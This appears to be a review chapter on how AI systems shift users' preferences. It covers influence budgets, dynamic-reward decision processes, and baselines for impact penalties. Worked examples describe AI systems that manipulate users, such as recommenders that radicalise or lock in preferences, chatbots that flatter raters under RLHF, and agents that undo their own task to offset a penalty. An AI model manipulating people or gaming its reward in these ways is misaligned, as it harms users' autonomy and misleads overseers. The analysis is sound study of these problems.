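B is a budget for cumulative influence. The rule uses δ_max to limit Δ(t), which is the whole gap from the baseline at time t, including earlier shifts. It therefore limits the size of the gap, not how fast it grows, although Kanwal and Tran describe δ_max as the largest shift permitted in a single step, meant to limit the speed of change. Suppose Ruth's interest would stay at 2 for ten weeks under the baseline, with B = 30 and δ_max = 3.

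| | Sudden change | Gradual change |
|---|---|---|
| Interest after one week | 5 | 2.5 |
| Interest after ten weeks | 5 | 7 |
| Largest weekly increase | 3 | 0.5 |
| Largest gap from the baseline | 3 | 5 |
| Sum of the ten weekly gaps | 30 | 27.5 |
| Admissible? | Yes | No |

The rule permits the sudden change but forbids the gradual one. To limit the speed of change, it would have to cap how much the gap can grow each week.

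The cumulative limit counts a change again at every step for as long as the change lasts. If the author comes to like mushrooms and his preferences stay 0.8 above the baseline, the total reaches 8 after ten weeks and 80 after a hundred. Any lasting change, however welcome, eventually exceeds any fixed limit. The formula also compares averages. If preferences are positions on a left–right scale, a policy that is equally likely to push Ruth three points left or three points right leaves her expected position unchanged, so the measured influence is zero. Measuring the distance for each possible outcome and then averaging would fix this.

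These problems look fixable, and Kanwal and Tran present their model as a sketch. They don't prove any theorems or report any experiments with it. The psychological research they review supports their assumptions that preferences have layers, change over time and form through interaction, but it doesn't test the constraints. They leave open how to measure distance, where to set the limits and which baseline to use. They also acknowledge that a baseline of no intervention is unsuitable when a person is already on a harmful path, as in addiction.

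The influence limits also don't depend on how the AI influences someone. The model separates what the AI does from how it presents it, and this could distinguish argument from repetition, but none of the four formulas uses that separation. If a good argument and a subliminal message moved Ruth's preferences equally far for equally long, they would use up the same amount of the budget.

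## Decision models in which the reward function changes

Kanwal and Tran use a person's final preferences to determine whether she endorses an AI's influence, but the answer might differ if they used her initial preferences or those she would have developed without the AI. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Micah Carroll, Davis Foote and colleagues, 2024) compares such choices of preferences in a single framework, the dynamic-reward Markov decision process (DR-MDP).

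### One reward function for each state of mind

An ordinary Markov decision process has a single reward function. A DR-MDP has:

- states of the world, s;
- cognitive states of the person, θ;
- actions the AI can take, a;
- a transition rule, T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), which gives the probability of each next state of the world and of the person; and
- a reward function for each cognitive state, R_θ(s, a, s′), which gives the value that someone in state θ places on the AI taking action a in s and ending up in s′.

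Because each cognitive state has its own reward function, a person in one state can evaluate what happens to her in another. Ruth can assign a low value today to a future in which she spends her evenings on political quarrels and enjoys them. Adding θ to the state of an ordinary process would not capture this, because the single reward for each step would most naturally represent her attitude at that step and leave out what she thought of it beforehand.

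A cognitive state θ includes anything that affects how a person evaluates the AI's actions, such as beliefs and moods as well as preferences. Carroll, Foote and colleagues define the reward function for θ as whatever the best available learning method would infer from a person in that state. News of an election can therefore change a person's reward function even if their preferences stay the same. Carroll, Foote and colleagues would rather not count such cases as reward changes, but they doubt that any method can completely separate beliefs from preferences.

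In the main example, an AI can at each step show Bob conspiracy theories, which turns him into a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which returns him to his natural state.

| AI's action | Value to Bob in his natural state | Value to Bob as a conspiracy theorist |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | −100 |
| Show him conspiracy theories | −100 | 100 |

Bob in his natural state wants the AI never to show him the theories, even if he were to become a conspiracy theorist. As a conspiracy theorist, he wants it always to show them. No policy is best according to both reward functions, so the process is what Carroll, Foote and colleagues call normatively ambiguous. Over three steps, starting from Bob's natural state, the totals are:

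| Policy | Total by natural Bob's values | Total by the conspiracy theorist's values | Total by his values at each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never show the theories | 30 | −300 | 30 |
| Always show the theories | −300 | 300 | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 |

The last column is the real-time reward. A recommender trained by reinforcement learning on clicks implicitly maximises something like it, because each click reflects the user's attitude at that moment. Over two steps, showing Bob the theories earns −100 + 100 = 0, while doing nothing earns 20. Over three or more steps, showing them earns more. The policy that maximises this reward therefore turns Bob into someone he did not want to become.

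Carroll, Foote and colleagues define influence by comparing a policy with an inaction policy, π_noop, under which the AI always does nothing. The natural reward evolution is the probability distribution over sequences of cognitive states that π_noop would produce. A policy influences the person if it produces a different distribution, and an objective creates an incentive for influence if every optimal policy influences the person. By this definition, the frozen recommender that polarised Ruth as a side effect had an incentive to influence her, although it had no instrumental control incentive on her opinion. Even an AI rewarded only for acting at random could have an incentive for influence, if its random actions changed people.

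### How far ahead the AI plans

Influence often reduces reward at first and increases it later. Carroll, Foote and colleagues study this trade-off for real-time reward in a finite DR-MDP with two cognitive states and no randomness. One of the AI's actions moves the person permanently from her original state to the other. They prove that if some policy earns a higher average reward per step after the change than any policy can earn without it, then every optimal policy changes her once the horizon is long enough.

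The proof depends on comparing a one-off loss with a lasting gain. Suppose Ruth clicks twice a day now and would click three times a day if she were polarised, but the recommender would lose 50 clicks by polarising her. It would recover that loss after 50 days, and a larger loss would only take longer to recover. The theorem does not cover Bob's case, because he reverts when the AI stops, but the same reasoning applies.

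Shortening the horizon doesn't remove every incentive to influence users, because some influence increases reward immediately. In another example from Carroll, Foote and colleagues, a recommender chooses between news and clickbait. Clickbait yields more reward at first but leaves the user disillusioned, so she values later recommendations less. A myopic recommender shows her clickbait, while one that plans further ahead shows her news until the last step, when clickbait can no longer reduce future reward. They report that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

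A longer horizon can therefore remove one kind of influence and introduce another. The same kind of influence can also become optimal and then stop being optimal as the horizon grows. In one constructed example, influence is optimal for horizons of 6 to 15 steps but not for shorter or longer ones.

It can also be hard to tell what a system's horizon is. Suppose a recommender always picks the video with the highest predicted watch time for the whole session, and engineers repeatedly retrain the predictor on the resulting sessions. Each choice looks myopic, but the predictions include the effects of later recommendations, and each round of retraining improves the policy that makes those recommendations. If the predictions are accurate enough, this process converges on the policy that long-horizon reinforcement learning would find.

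### Serving a person's first preferences

If choosing a horizon cannot solve the problem, designers might instead fix the standard of evaluation by scoring every step against the person's initial preferences. The AI then cannot gain by changing the standard, but it may still gain by changing the person or by preventing her from changing.

If Bob starts in his natural state, such an AI leaves him alone. If he starts as a conspiracy theorist, it keeps showing him conspiracy theories, and if he stops believing them, it converts him back. Carroll, Foote and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Periodically relearning his preferences would not necessarily help, because by then Bob would ask for more conspiracy theories.

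Lock-in can also stop people from trying things they might come to enjoy. In one example, a player in a cooking game prefers serving soup to loading onions but comes to enjoy whatever she does. A robot that optimizes for her initial preferences has an incentive to keep her away from the onions, even when loading one would raise the score.

The "writer's curse", adapted from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), shows the opposite effect. A man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. He wouldn't pursue poetry on his own, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. Once he was a poet, he would hate it. Poetry is still worth it by his initial preferences, so the assistant pushes him into it and keeps him there, although he now values each further step at −10. The assistant has moved him away from the preferences it serves. A more negative value than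 −10 would make the result arbitrarily bad by his later preferences.

### Eight ways to choose whose evaluation counts

Carroll, Foote and colleagues compare eight objectives. In the table, R_θ is short for R_θ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁), the value of step t to someone in state θ, and H marks the end of the interaction. Under each objective, the AI maximises the expected value of the sum shown.

| Objective | Formula | Reason for using it | Main problem |
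|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Σₜ R_{θₜ} | The person living through each moment should judge it | The AI gains by making people easier to please |
| Final | Σₜ R_{θ_H} | People often judge better in hindsight | It ignores what they thought before the AI influenced them |
| Initial | Σₜ R_{θ₀} | The AI cannot change the standard | It can lock preferences in or push people away from them |
| Natural shifts | Σₜ Σ_θ P(θₜ = θ under π_noop) × R_θ | The standard can develop as it would without the AI | The AI can still change the person, and gets no credit for improving on her natural course |
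| Constrained real-time | Σₜ R_{θₜ}, using only policies that preserve the natural reward evolution | Real-time reward seems safe if influence is impossible | Few useful policies may qualify |
| Myopic | R_{θₜ} for the current step only | The AI cannot plan to change future preferences | Some influence pays off immediately |
| Privileged | Σₜ R_{θ*} for one chosen state, θ* | One state may be the right judge | Someone has to choose it, and serving it can still move the person away from it |
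| ParetoUD | Find an efficient policy that every reachable θ rates at least as highly as inaction | The AI should not leave any version of the person worse off | Inaction may be the only such policy |

Final reward gives the AI the most freedom to manipulate. An AI maximizing it turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist even if the interaction lasts one step, because once converted he values that step at 100 instead of 10. Carroll, Foote and colleagues see a resemblance to reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training chatbots on people's ratings of their answers. The rater judges an answer after reading all of it, so a chatbot can get a higher rating by flattering her or sounding authoritative.

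Summing real-time reward shows that Bob's later satisfaction outweighs his initial objection only if his two states use the same scale. If natural Bob knew how the AI would add up the numbers, he could report −10,000 instead of −100 to protect himself, and the conspiracy theorist could then raise his own figures in reply. Real-time reward can also favor influence when a person prefers inaction both before and after the change. Suppose she values inaction at 5 and influence at 0 before the change, and inaction at 25 and influence at 20 after it. Over three steps, two rounds of influence followed by inaction earn 0 + 20 + 25 = 45, while constant inaction earns 15.

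Designers can avoid comparing the states by choosing one and privileging its reward function. The chosen state could even be an ideal one that the person will never reach, such as the one she would be in if she knew more and thought faster. But designers would need to know what she would want in that state and justify choosing it.

The **natural-shifts reward** is meant to avoid lock-in. Suppose Charlie, who uses a therapy chatbot, endorses unhealthy patterns of thought that he would have come to question on his own. A chatbot that served his initial preferences would keep encouraging those patterns, while one with a natural-shifts reward would start to judge its replies by the doubts he would have developed. The natural preference shifts that Carroll and colleagues used for recommenders in 2022 have a similar role, but their baseline is random items instead of inaction.

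This objective doesn't help Derek, however. Without the assistant, he would still have longed to be a poet, so his natural preferences also favour pushing him into poetry. Similarly, the user would still find clickbait attractive if she had seen only news, so the recommender keeps showing it to her after she is disillusioned. In both cases, the objective evaluates what happens to people after they change using the attitudes they would have had if they hadn't changed.

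**Constrained real-time reward** rules out such changes directly. The AI maximises real-time reward using only policies that leave the natural reward evolution unchanged. This protects both Derek and the clickbait user, but it also forbids helping someone to like mushrooms, even if he very much wants to. Nearly any slate a recommender shows might change something about the user, so requiring an exact match with the natural evolution would leave it little to recommend.

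The constraint compares probabilities, not what would have happened to a particular person, so an AI can satisfy it and still change that person's preferences. Suppose there is a one-half chance that a friend invites Ruth to a meeting, and that without the AI she would take up politics if he invited her and not otherwise. An AI could discourage her from politics whenever he invites her and persuade her to take it up whenever he doesn't. The probability that she takes up politics would still be one half, even though the AI would have reversed the outcome in every case.

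**ParetoUD.** This objective permits influence if every version of the person would accept it. Let EU_θ(π) be the expected total reward of policy π by the values of someone in state θ. A policy is unambiguously desirable if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every reachable θ.

Among these policies, the AI picks one that is Pareto efficient, meaning that no other policy would be better for one state without being worse for another. This never requires comparing the strength of preferences between states. It generalises the philosopher Richard Pettigrew's test for nudges, which requires the person to judge a nudge beneficial both before and after it.

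If the AI shows Bob the theories even once in three steps, natural Bob's total falls from 30 to −80, so only inaction qualifies. Taylor, however, is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. The current Taylor would be equally happy with either, the future cook would prefer cooking, and the future teacher would prefer teaching. All three versions of Taylor agree that staying stuck is worst, so the AI may encourage either career. The objective does not specify which one, although the choice determines who Taylor becomes.

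ParetoUD would also protect Beth, since her enthusiasm afterwards cannot cancel the objection she would have had beforehand. However, the rule rejects a policy if the person would object to it in any state that some policy could produce, even a manipulative policy. Suppose an AI could help Ruth to sleep better, which would please her now and afterwards. If a different AI could have talked her into believing that sleep is a sign of weakness, the rule would reject the help, because she would object to it in that state.

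The optimal policies for the three examples so far are given below. Bob and the clickbait user start in their natural states. The privileged objective is omitted because its result depends on which state is chosen.

| Objective | Bob | Derek | News or clickbait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Shows him the theories | Leaves him alone | News until the last step |
| Final | Shows him the theories | Pushes him until the last step | News |
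| Initial | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry | Clickbait |
| Natural shifts | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry | Clickbait |
| Constrained real-time | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | News |
| Myopic | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry | Clickbait until she is disillusioned |
| ParetoUD | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | News |

Only constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD avoid failure in all three cases, and they do so by choosing inaction every time (showing news counts as inaction in the last example). These are toy examples with chosen numbers, so they show that each failure is possible, not how often it would occur.

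### The same numbers for manipulation and growth

The result that matters most for autonomy comes from an example with the same numbers but a different story. Diana is tired and scrolling through bad news on the couch. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise or do nothing. While she is tired, she values being left alone at 10 and being nudged at −100. A nudge energises her, and she then values being nudged at 100 and being left alone at −100, even for times when she is tired.

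Diana's case has the same rewards and transitions as Bob's, so an objective that relies only on this structure must treat the two alike. Under real-time reward, the system shows Bob the theories and nudges Diana, while under ParetoUD it leaves them both alone. If it is right to leave Bob alone and nudge Diana, no such objective gets both cases right. Carroll, Foote and colleagues conclude that the correct behaviour, even if it exists, may not be identifiable from a DR-MDP's structure.

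They are not certain that the trainer should nudge Diana, since this might be paternalistic. Someone who would leave both of them alone can accept ParetoUD's verdict here. But it is easy to find cases where that verdict is less attractive, such as someone who hated practising the piano as a child and is grateful for it at thirty. Kanwal and Tran point out that public health campaigns treat changing people's wish to smoke as legitimate.

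The model has trouble when a person objects to a change beforehand and approves of it afterwards, as both the grateful pianist and Beth do. Growth that the person wanted from the beginning doesn't raise this problem. Daniel, for example, wanted to learn to love jazz, so his initial reward function would favour the change and his numbers would differ from Bob's.

One could object that the model is incomplete. If manipulation matters to Bob, a good method of learning his preferences should detect this, and his numbers should differ from Diana's. Carroll, Foote and colleagues reply that people cannot report everything relevant as a reward, and that the same numbers could still occur in both cases. Designers could also write a separate objective for each story, but a general-purpose assistant would face too many situations for this.

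Richer variables would help more. For example, a variable could be 1 if the person's own reflection produced the change and 0 if the change bypassed it. Bob's change might get a 0, and Diana's might get a 1 if the trainer reminds her of reasons she accepts. An objective could then penalise changes marked 0.

But this works only because we know what the 1 stands for and have decided it is better. If 1 meant that the AI had worn the person down until she gave in, the model would have the same structure, but the penalty would protect the wrong people. A richer model can represent a judgment about legitimacy, but someone has to supply that judgment. Historical theories of autonomy are attempts to supply it.

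*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) examines which period's moral preferences an AI should follow if a user's preferences change. Its answer depends on why they changed. If the later decisions reflect well-formed preferences, the AI should follow those preferences. If the user deliberated over all the information for the earlier decisions but not for the later ones, there is a case for ignoring the change.

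Kanwal and Tran list DR-MDPs among their keywords. Their limit on factual errors would probably rule out Bob's case, because his new preferences rest on false beliefs, but not necessarily Diana's. It would miss a feed that gave someone a taste for outrage without telling her anything false.

### Preferences about being influenced

The DR-MDP's reward function, R_θ(s, a, s′), also has no term for the change from θ to θ′. Carroll, Foote and colleagues acknowledge that people such as Bob and Diana can therefore express a preference about influence only implicitly, through the value they place on the AI's actions and their results in the world.

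For example, an article might have no effect on Ruth's interests on most days but change them when she is tired. She doesn't mind reading it unless it changes her interests. Unless the state of the world includes whether her interests changed, both outcomes receive the same reward.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues suggest letting reward functions evaluate transitions between reward functions. This would directly represent preferences about preference change, so Bob could object to becoming a conspiracy theorist as well as to seeing the theories. If the model recorded how his opinion changed, he could also accept one route to a new opinion and reject another. But the change might also alter his view of the route, as with Ruth's attitude to repetition.

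### Whole populations

A DR-MDP usually represents one person, but θ could also stand for the combined preferences of a group. Carroll, Foote and colleagues warn that the same problem arises for groups. In Parkes and Procaccia's 2013 model of repeated collective decisions, the optimal rule may start with actions that everyone dislikes if those actions make people's preferences agree later.

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, study populations with a different kind of model, in which AI assistants follow fixed rules instead of choosing actions to maximise a reward. Each user has a list of values, V, and her assistant has an estimate of them, M. A third list, E, represents the values that would best suit her social environment. At each step, M moves a fraction λ of the way towards V, and V changes by

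α(M − V) + w_learn(E − V) + w_soc(neighbours' average − V) + a small random amount.

The four terms represent the assistant's pull, learning from experience, social influence and personal exploration. Tomašev and colleagues call α "alignment strength", though they acknowledge that this use may not be standard. α measures how strongly the assistant pulls the user towards its record of her past values, and an assistant could serve someone's values well with only a weak pull.

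For a single user in an environment that drifts at a steady speed v, the gap between her values and the environment settles at

(α + λ) / (λ × w_learn) × v.

With the default settings, α = λ = 0.1 and w_learn = 0.05, the user is 40 steps behind. Without the assistant's pull, she would be 20 steps behind. With the pull but a faster update of the assistant's estimate, λ = 0.5, she would be 24 steps behind. The paper proves that the combined error of user and assistant always rises with α, the strength of the pull. In simulations of 1,000 users with assistants, a stronger pull also slowed recovery from sudden changes.

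This resembles reward lock-in, but Bob's AI locks in his preferences because that raises its score. These assistants hold people back because the model's equations assume that they do, so the model is more useful for showing how such an effect would spread than for showing that it exists.

One way it could spread is through institutions. If the environment itself follows people's average values at a rate κ, its speed falls from v to

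v / (1 + (κ / w_learn) × (1 + α / λ)).

When κ equals w_learn, society changes at half its original speed if the assistants exert no pull, and at a third if they exert the default pull. Tomašev and colleagues call this double stagnation. They also prove that people who mostly copy their neighbours converge on an average that may suit none of their communities. In that proof, each assistant has already caught up with its user and no longer pulls on them, so the result is about social influence, not AI.

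The proposed remedy is to weaken the pull when a user's values are far from the environment and restore it once they are close. In simulation, this frees users from outdated values. However, a real assistant would need to estimate E, and the remedy assumes that people's values ought to move to E.

Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that their model cannot distinguish adaptive drift from harmful drift, such as the erosion of human rights protections, which a strong pull towards the past might guard against. In effect, E is a privileged standard that changes over time. The same equations could describe a society abandoning an old prejudice or one taking up Bob's conspiracy theories.

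## Choosing the baseline trajectory

To say that an AI system influenced someone, we have to answer "relative to what?", as *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* puts it. The models described so far use different baselines, including inaction, random recommendations and the person's own initial preferences. As in Ruth's case, the choice of baseline can change both the size and direction of an induced preference shift.

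### Six baselines for one user

Suppose Peter's interest in politics is 4 out of 10 when he joins a platform and 7 a year later. Suppose also that we somehow know what it would have been in every alternative scenario.

| Baseline | Interest after a year | Induced preference shift | What the comparison measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial preferences | 4 | +3 | How far he has moved since joining |
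| No platform | 3 | +4 | The effect of the platform as a whole |
| Random items | 6 | +1 | The effect of choosing items for him |
| Trusted default policy (friends' posts, newest first) | 5 | +2 | The effect of departing from a rule the designers accept |
| Previous recommender | 8 | −1 | The effect of the latest update |
| Informed user | 7 | 0 | His distance from where full information would have taken him |

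The first row is the easiest to calculate, but it mixes the platform's effect with everything else that happened to Peter. Without the platform, his interest would have fallen to 3, perhaps because an election was over, so the platform's effect was larger than his net change of three points.

A random feed influences Peter too, although it looks neutral because nobody chooses the items for him. It would have left him three points more interested in politics than no platform at all, presumably because the site carries a lot of political content. The platform's total effect is four points, of which personal selection accounts for only one. The effect of a random feed depends on the catalogue. If writers have learned that the recommender favours political quarrels, a random draw from their work will contain many quarrels.

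Carroll and colleagues intend random recommendations to approximate both having no recommender and being an omniscient user. If having no recommender means having no feed, the first ideal puts Peter at 3 and the second puts him at 7, and no single trajectory can be close to both. The practical argument for random recommendations is that a platform can show them to people, whereas nobody can collect data from omniscient users.

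Companies can compare a new recommender with the previous one even more easily, but the comparison may make the new one look better than it is. In the table, the new system appears to reduce Peter's interest in politics only because the old one would have raised it more. A series of updates could also each raise his interest by half a point, and each would look harmless compared with the one before. The previous system also changes as it keeps learning from its users, as one system did after the bedtime messages that Luo and colleagues studied. A company that uses last month's system as its baseline would have to freeze what that system had learned as well as its code.

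Using a trusted default policy as the baseline depends on someone's reasons for trusting it. Even showing the newest posts first gives more space to friends who post often.

The informed user is the only baseline here meant to represent where Peter's preferences ought to have gone. However, learning everything relevant would change him, and the result might depend on what he read first. A shift of zero also doesn't show how he reached his current preferences, since the platform could have used outrage to bring him to the same 7 that he would have reached with full information through months of careful reading.

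### How a penalty changes the baseline's effects

A baseline can cause new problems once designers penalise a system for departing from it. AI safety researchers discovered this while trying to stop agents from causing side effects, such as breaking a vase on the way across a room. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, score each step by

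reward − β × d(actual state, baseline state)

where d measures how far the two states differ and β sets the weight of the penalty. They tested three baselines in small simulated worlds.

The starting-state baseline is the world as it was when the agent began. In one test, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer, and the agent can reach its goal without touching the dish. But under two of the three measures of difference, the agent took the dish off the belt, because the customer eating the sushi would change the world irreversibly. Krakovna and colleagues call this interference. A platform that lost points whenever Peter's interest differed from 4 would have a similar reason to interfere. His interest would fall to 3 if left alone, so the platform would show him just enough politics to keep it at 4.

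The inaction baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had done nothing from the start. It removes the incentive to take the sushi, because the customer would have eaten it anyway, but it can lead to what Krakovna and colleagues call offsetting. In another test, the agent is rewarded for taking a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. The vase would have broken without the agent, so an intact vase counts as a departure from the baseline. Under several versions of the penalty, the agent rescued the vase, collected the reward and put the vase back on the belt. Similarly, an app that earns a fee when a smoker stops wanting cigarettes could collect the fee and then reduce its penalty by bringing back his craving, because he would still want cigarettes without the app.

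The stepwise inaction baseline is what would have happened if the agent had done nothing instead of its last action, so each change counts only once. Suppose a feed raises someone's interest by half a point a week for six weeks, and that interest would otherwise have stayed level. The stepwise penalties add up to 3. With the ordinary inaction baseline, they add up to 0.5 + 1 + 1.5 + 2 + 2.5 + 3 = 10.5, and they grow by another 3 every week for as long as the change lasts. Any lasting change eventually exhausts Kanwal and Tran's influence budget, a fault that a stepwise baseline would avoid.

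The simplest stepwise baseline misses delayed effects. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase will break whether or not the agent acts again, so the agent is never penalized for the damage. Krakovna and colleagues deal with this by predicting what would follow from each state if the agent remained inactive, and comparing the predictions. With this correction, the stepwise baseline led to neither interference nor offsetting in their tests.

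*Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Krakovna, 2020) describes a remaining problem. A self-driving car accelerates towards a crossing where it will meet a red light and a pedestrian. It incurs the penalty for the predicted collision as soon as it accelerates, whether or not it later stops. At the light, doing nothing means driving on, so the collision has become the default and the penalty gives the car no reason to brake. Similarly, a recommender might add Peter to a partisan group whose members will message him for months. It would incur the penalty when it added him, and removing him later would not reduce it.

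Undoing an effect is therefore desirable in Peter's case but not in the smoker's, where the effect was the purpose of the app. Vika suggests returning to the ordinary inaction baseline and rewarding the agent as long as its task remains done. The app would earn a fee for every month in which the smoker did not want cigarettes. This works if designers can specify which preference change is the task. They can do this for a smoker who has asked for help. They can't do it for Peter's politics, so Farquhar and colleagues treat political views as a delicate state.

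The measure of difference matters as well as the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues' measure, relative reachability, tracks how much harder it has become for the agent to reach other states of the world. A version for preferences might measure how much harder it has become for Peter to lose his interest in politics or acquire a different interest. This would be closer to Mele's concern with values that people can't shed than a difference in points would be. But it would have to count only changes Peter could make himself, not those a recommender could make for him.

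### A world without the system

Peter's no-platform figure of 3 describes a world in which nobody has the platform, so we could not find it by closing his account for a year. His friends would still use the platform and tell him what they had read there, and newspapers would still favour stories that do well on it. His interest might end at 5, giving an induced preference shift of 2.

A randomised trial that closes some people's accounts on a platform can estimate the average effect of leaving while others stay. To estimate the effect of the platform's existence, researchers would have to remove it from whole communities that have little contact with people who still use it. Such communities may no longer exist for a platform with a billion users.

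It can also be unclear what counts as doing nothing. An inactive feed might be a blank page or a chronological list of posts, which is itself a ranking. A therapy chatbot that does nothing leaves a distressed person's message unanswered, which could harm him. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* acknowledges that inaction is hard to define in practice, and argues that designers should be especially cautious about influence where inaction is hardest to define. The advice seems sound, but it gives designers no way to calculate the preference shift.

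### Defaults that are already bad

Krakovna and colleagues point out another weakness of using inaction as the baseline. If a car is on a winding road, doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash, so the penalty would not discourage the agent from spilling coffee in the car. Following the road would be a better default, but such defaults are hard to define without referring to the particular task. A commenter on Krakovna's post suggested training a deliberately simple policy to represent what normally happens.

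Another commenter asked whether a baseline should account for what ought to happen. Vika replied that the baseline describes what happens by default and is meant to avoid penalising the agent for effects it did not cause. This is reasonable in the vase and sushi examples, but less so if designers treat the default as a safe course for someone's preferences.

Suppose Peter's interest in politics would have fallen to 3 without the platform because his state broadcaster teaches that politics is no business of ordinary people. The platform carries independent reporting, and he becomes interested. Measured against the no-platform baseline, this is the largest shift in the table, so a penalty on shifts would encourage the system to keep him as uninterested as the propaganda would have made him. Deprivation causes the same problem. Without any AI system, the woman in Marilyn Friedman's example would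 go on wanting to obey her husband, so a system that led her to question this would count as an influence, but her upbringing would not. Using her initial preferences as the baseline would be no better, because her upbringing produced those too.

Kanwal and Tran argue that the right baseline depends on a person's culture and stage of development. They suggest that in education, we might compare an AI system with a human tutor instead of with no intervention. If a child's interest in mathematics would be 3 without teaching, 6 with a human tutor and 7 with an AI tutor, the induced preference shift is 1 relative to the human tutor, instead of 4 relative to no teaching. They add that protecting people's agency may require intervention where their existing trajectories reflect discrimination or violence.

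The case for adjusting the baseline to a child's stage of development is fairly strong, because children cannot develop considered preferences without other people's influence, so leaving a child alone is not neutral. Adjusting it to culture is riskier. If the ordinary tutor in Peter's country repeats the broadcaster's message, an AI tutor that did the same would have an induced preference shift of zero. A cultural baseline would therefore need some independent test of whether the culture's usual methods of persuasion are acceptable.

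### When something else would have caused the same change

Even a well-chosen baseline can hide what a system did in cases of preemption, like that of the friend who would have sent Ruth the articles her feed already carried. Suppose Peter has such a friend, and that either source would raise his interest from 4 to 7. In equations, where 1 means that a source supplies the articles and 0 that it doesn't:

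- Friend = 1 − Feed
- Interest = 4 + 3 × (the larger of Feed and Friend)

| | Feed | Friend | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 1 | 0 | 7 |
| No political feed, and the friend responds | 0 | 1 | 7 |
| No political feed, and the friend stays silent | 0 | 0 | 4 |

The ordinary comparison is between the first two rows, so the induced preference shift is zero even though the feed did all the work.

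Theories of actual causation, which try to define when one particular event caused another, handle such cases better. The standard illustration, which *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality* (2026) repeats, has two children, Suzy and Billy, throwing rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and is the cause, even if Billy's would have broken the bottle a moment later. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, state Joseph Halpern's definition in a form that compares alternatives. One event rather than another caused one outcome rather than another if:

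1. the event and the outcome both happened;
2. with some set of other variables (possibly none) held at their actual values, replacing the event with its alternative would have led to the alternative outcome; and
3. the event has no unnecessary parts.

If we hold the friend's silence fixed, removing the political feed leaves Peter at 4. The feed is therefore a cause of his being at 7 rather than 4.

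The friend might instead have sent the articles regardless, so that Peter got them from both sources. This is a case of overdetermination, in which removing either source makes no difference but removing both does. On Halpern's definition, the two sources together are the cause and each is part of it. Similarly, if the sources were two platforms, each company could correctly report an induced preference shift of zero even though together they had moved Peter by three points. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) finds this problem in a measure of how far moving agents restrict one another. When two agents accelerate towards a third from opposite sides, each has a responsibility score of zero, although together they leave it nowhere to go. The paper recommends measuring the responsibility of groups in such cases.

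We can use actual causation to determine whether the feed was a cause, but not how much it contributed. Suppose that without the feed, the friend would have sent only a few articles, enough to bring Peter's interest to 5. The feed's contribution is 2 points if we let the friend respond to its removal and 3 if we hold his silence fixed. Both figures are useful. The first is how much Peter's interest would fall without the feed, and the second is how much of his interest actually came through it.

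*Counterfactual harm* (2022) calculates the second kind of figure for a theft. Alice steals Bob's golf clubs, and Eve would have stolen them if Alice had not. The paper compares what happened with a case in which Alice leaves the clubs alone and Eve still does not steal them. Like a path-specific objective, the calculation excludes one route by which an action has effects, in this case the route through Eve.

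Actual causation doesn't remove the need for a baseline either, because its definition compares the event with an alternative. In the first table, Peter's feed rather than a random one caused an interest of 7 rather than 6, and having the platform rather than not having it caused an interest of 7 rather than 3. Beckers and colleagues find that a definition of harm needs a default too. They discuss a drone that bombs a refugee camp by mistake just before rebels would have killed everyone in it. They use actual causation to explain why the drone caused the deaths, but they also compare an outcome's value with a default value to decide whether it is harmful.

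Beckers and colleagues expect people to disagree about that default. In one of their examples, an AI system misses an operable brain tumour and the patient dies. The family compares this with what a human doctor would probably have found. The hospital replies that the system is more accurate than doctors overall, so the death should be compared with the other outcomes of a policy of using it. Beckers and colleagues see it as an advantage of their definition that it shows exactly where the two sides disagree. A platform and its critics could similarly disagree over whether to compare a feed with what a human editor would produce or with the average result of personalised feeds.

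Philosophers and computer scientists are still revising the definition. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) lists several proposals by Beckers. One from 2021 defines a cause as a necessary part of a set of conditions sufficient for the outcome, and one from 2025 covers models in which the causes do not fully determine the result. The 2025 version suits preferences better, since few people respond to a feed in a perfectly predictable way. But any version requires us to know that the friend was ready to send the articles, which a platform's logs would not show.

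### Does a historical theory need a baseline?

There is a good argument that the size of an induced preference shift is a poor guide to whether the preference is the person's own. Suppose that on the day Beth was brainwashed into devotion to philosophy, she was about to open a book whose arguments would have made her just as devoted. Her induced preference shift would be zero, but the brainwashers would still have bypassed her judgment. Mele's conditions concern what happened to her and whether she can now shed the value, not what she would otherwise have come to value. Conversely, a good teacher can cause a very large shift without making anyone less autonomous.

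Historical theories often use counterfactual comparisons. Elster's fox dislikes the grapes because they are out of reach, which suggests that he would still want them if he could reach them. Christman asks whether a person would have resisted a process if she had attended to it. These comparisons change the fox's options or the person's attention, but not the recommender. They also describe the process, whereas a baseline trajectory for preferences provides a value to subtract from the observed preferences.

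A better reason to think autonomy is relative to a baseline is that words like "bypass" and "distort" make sense only if there is some normal way for a person's capacities to work. Nobody reflects on every influence, so we need to know how much reflection is enough, and the answer may differ between children and adults or between cultures. We therefore still face Kanwal and Tran's question about context, but now it is about how preferences form. *Walden Two* shows why local custom can't settle it, since conditioning is the normal way to acquire preferences there.

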